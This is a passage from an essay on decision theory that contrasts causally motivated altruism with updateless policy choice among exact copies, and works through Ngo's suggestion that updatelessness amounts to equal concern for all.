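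One way to decide is to look at what the agent believes its act will cause. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* makes a similar point about biology, where two mathematically equivalent models of altruism differ in how clearly they separate one cause from another. Nora helps Sam because she cares about him, and she expects her help to cause the benefit. Ruth fills her bag because her twin will have filled the other one, a benefit that arrives whether or not she causes it. This distinction is clear if we know their reasons but much harder to draw from their choices alone, particularly when the players are exact copies. In the position of O. Henry's couple, two selfish twins would do best if each sold with a probability of one in six, and so would two perfect altruists who had to use the same odds as each other.

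Ngo speculated that how updateless people are and how altruistic they are may be more or less the same measurement. There is an extreme case in which he is nearly right. Suppose Ruth follows whatever policy would have looked best before she knew which of *n* people she would be, with an equal chance of being each of them. Her expected welfare from a policy is then:

(1/*n*) × (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

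where each *w* is one person's welfare under that policy. This is simply the average, so she would act exactly like someone who cared about everyone equally, and she would give her painkiller to the man in the dentist's waiting room if his toothache were worse than hers.

A reader of Ngo's remarks objected that this is an odd use of "updateless", because it describes someone who has taken herself out of her utility function. The objection has some force, because an ordinary updateless agent ignores what it has learned about coins and cards, while this Ruth has to ignore which person she is, and a selfish value can't be stated without that information. She might say she is still selfish and only following a policy. The difference between her and Nora would then show only when there was nothing to decide. For example, if the man's toothache went away by itself, Nora would be pleased for him,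 but Ruth wouldn't care.
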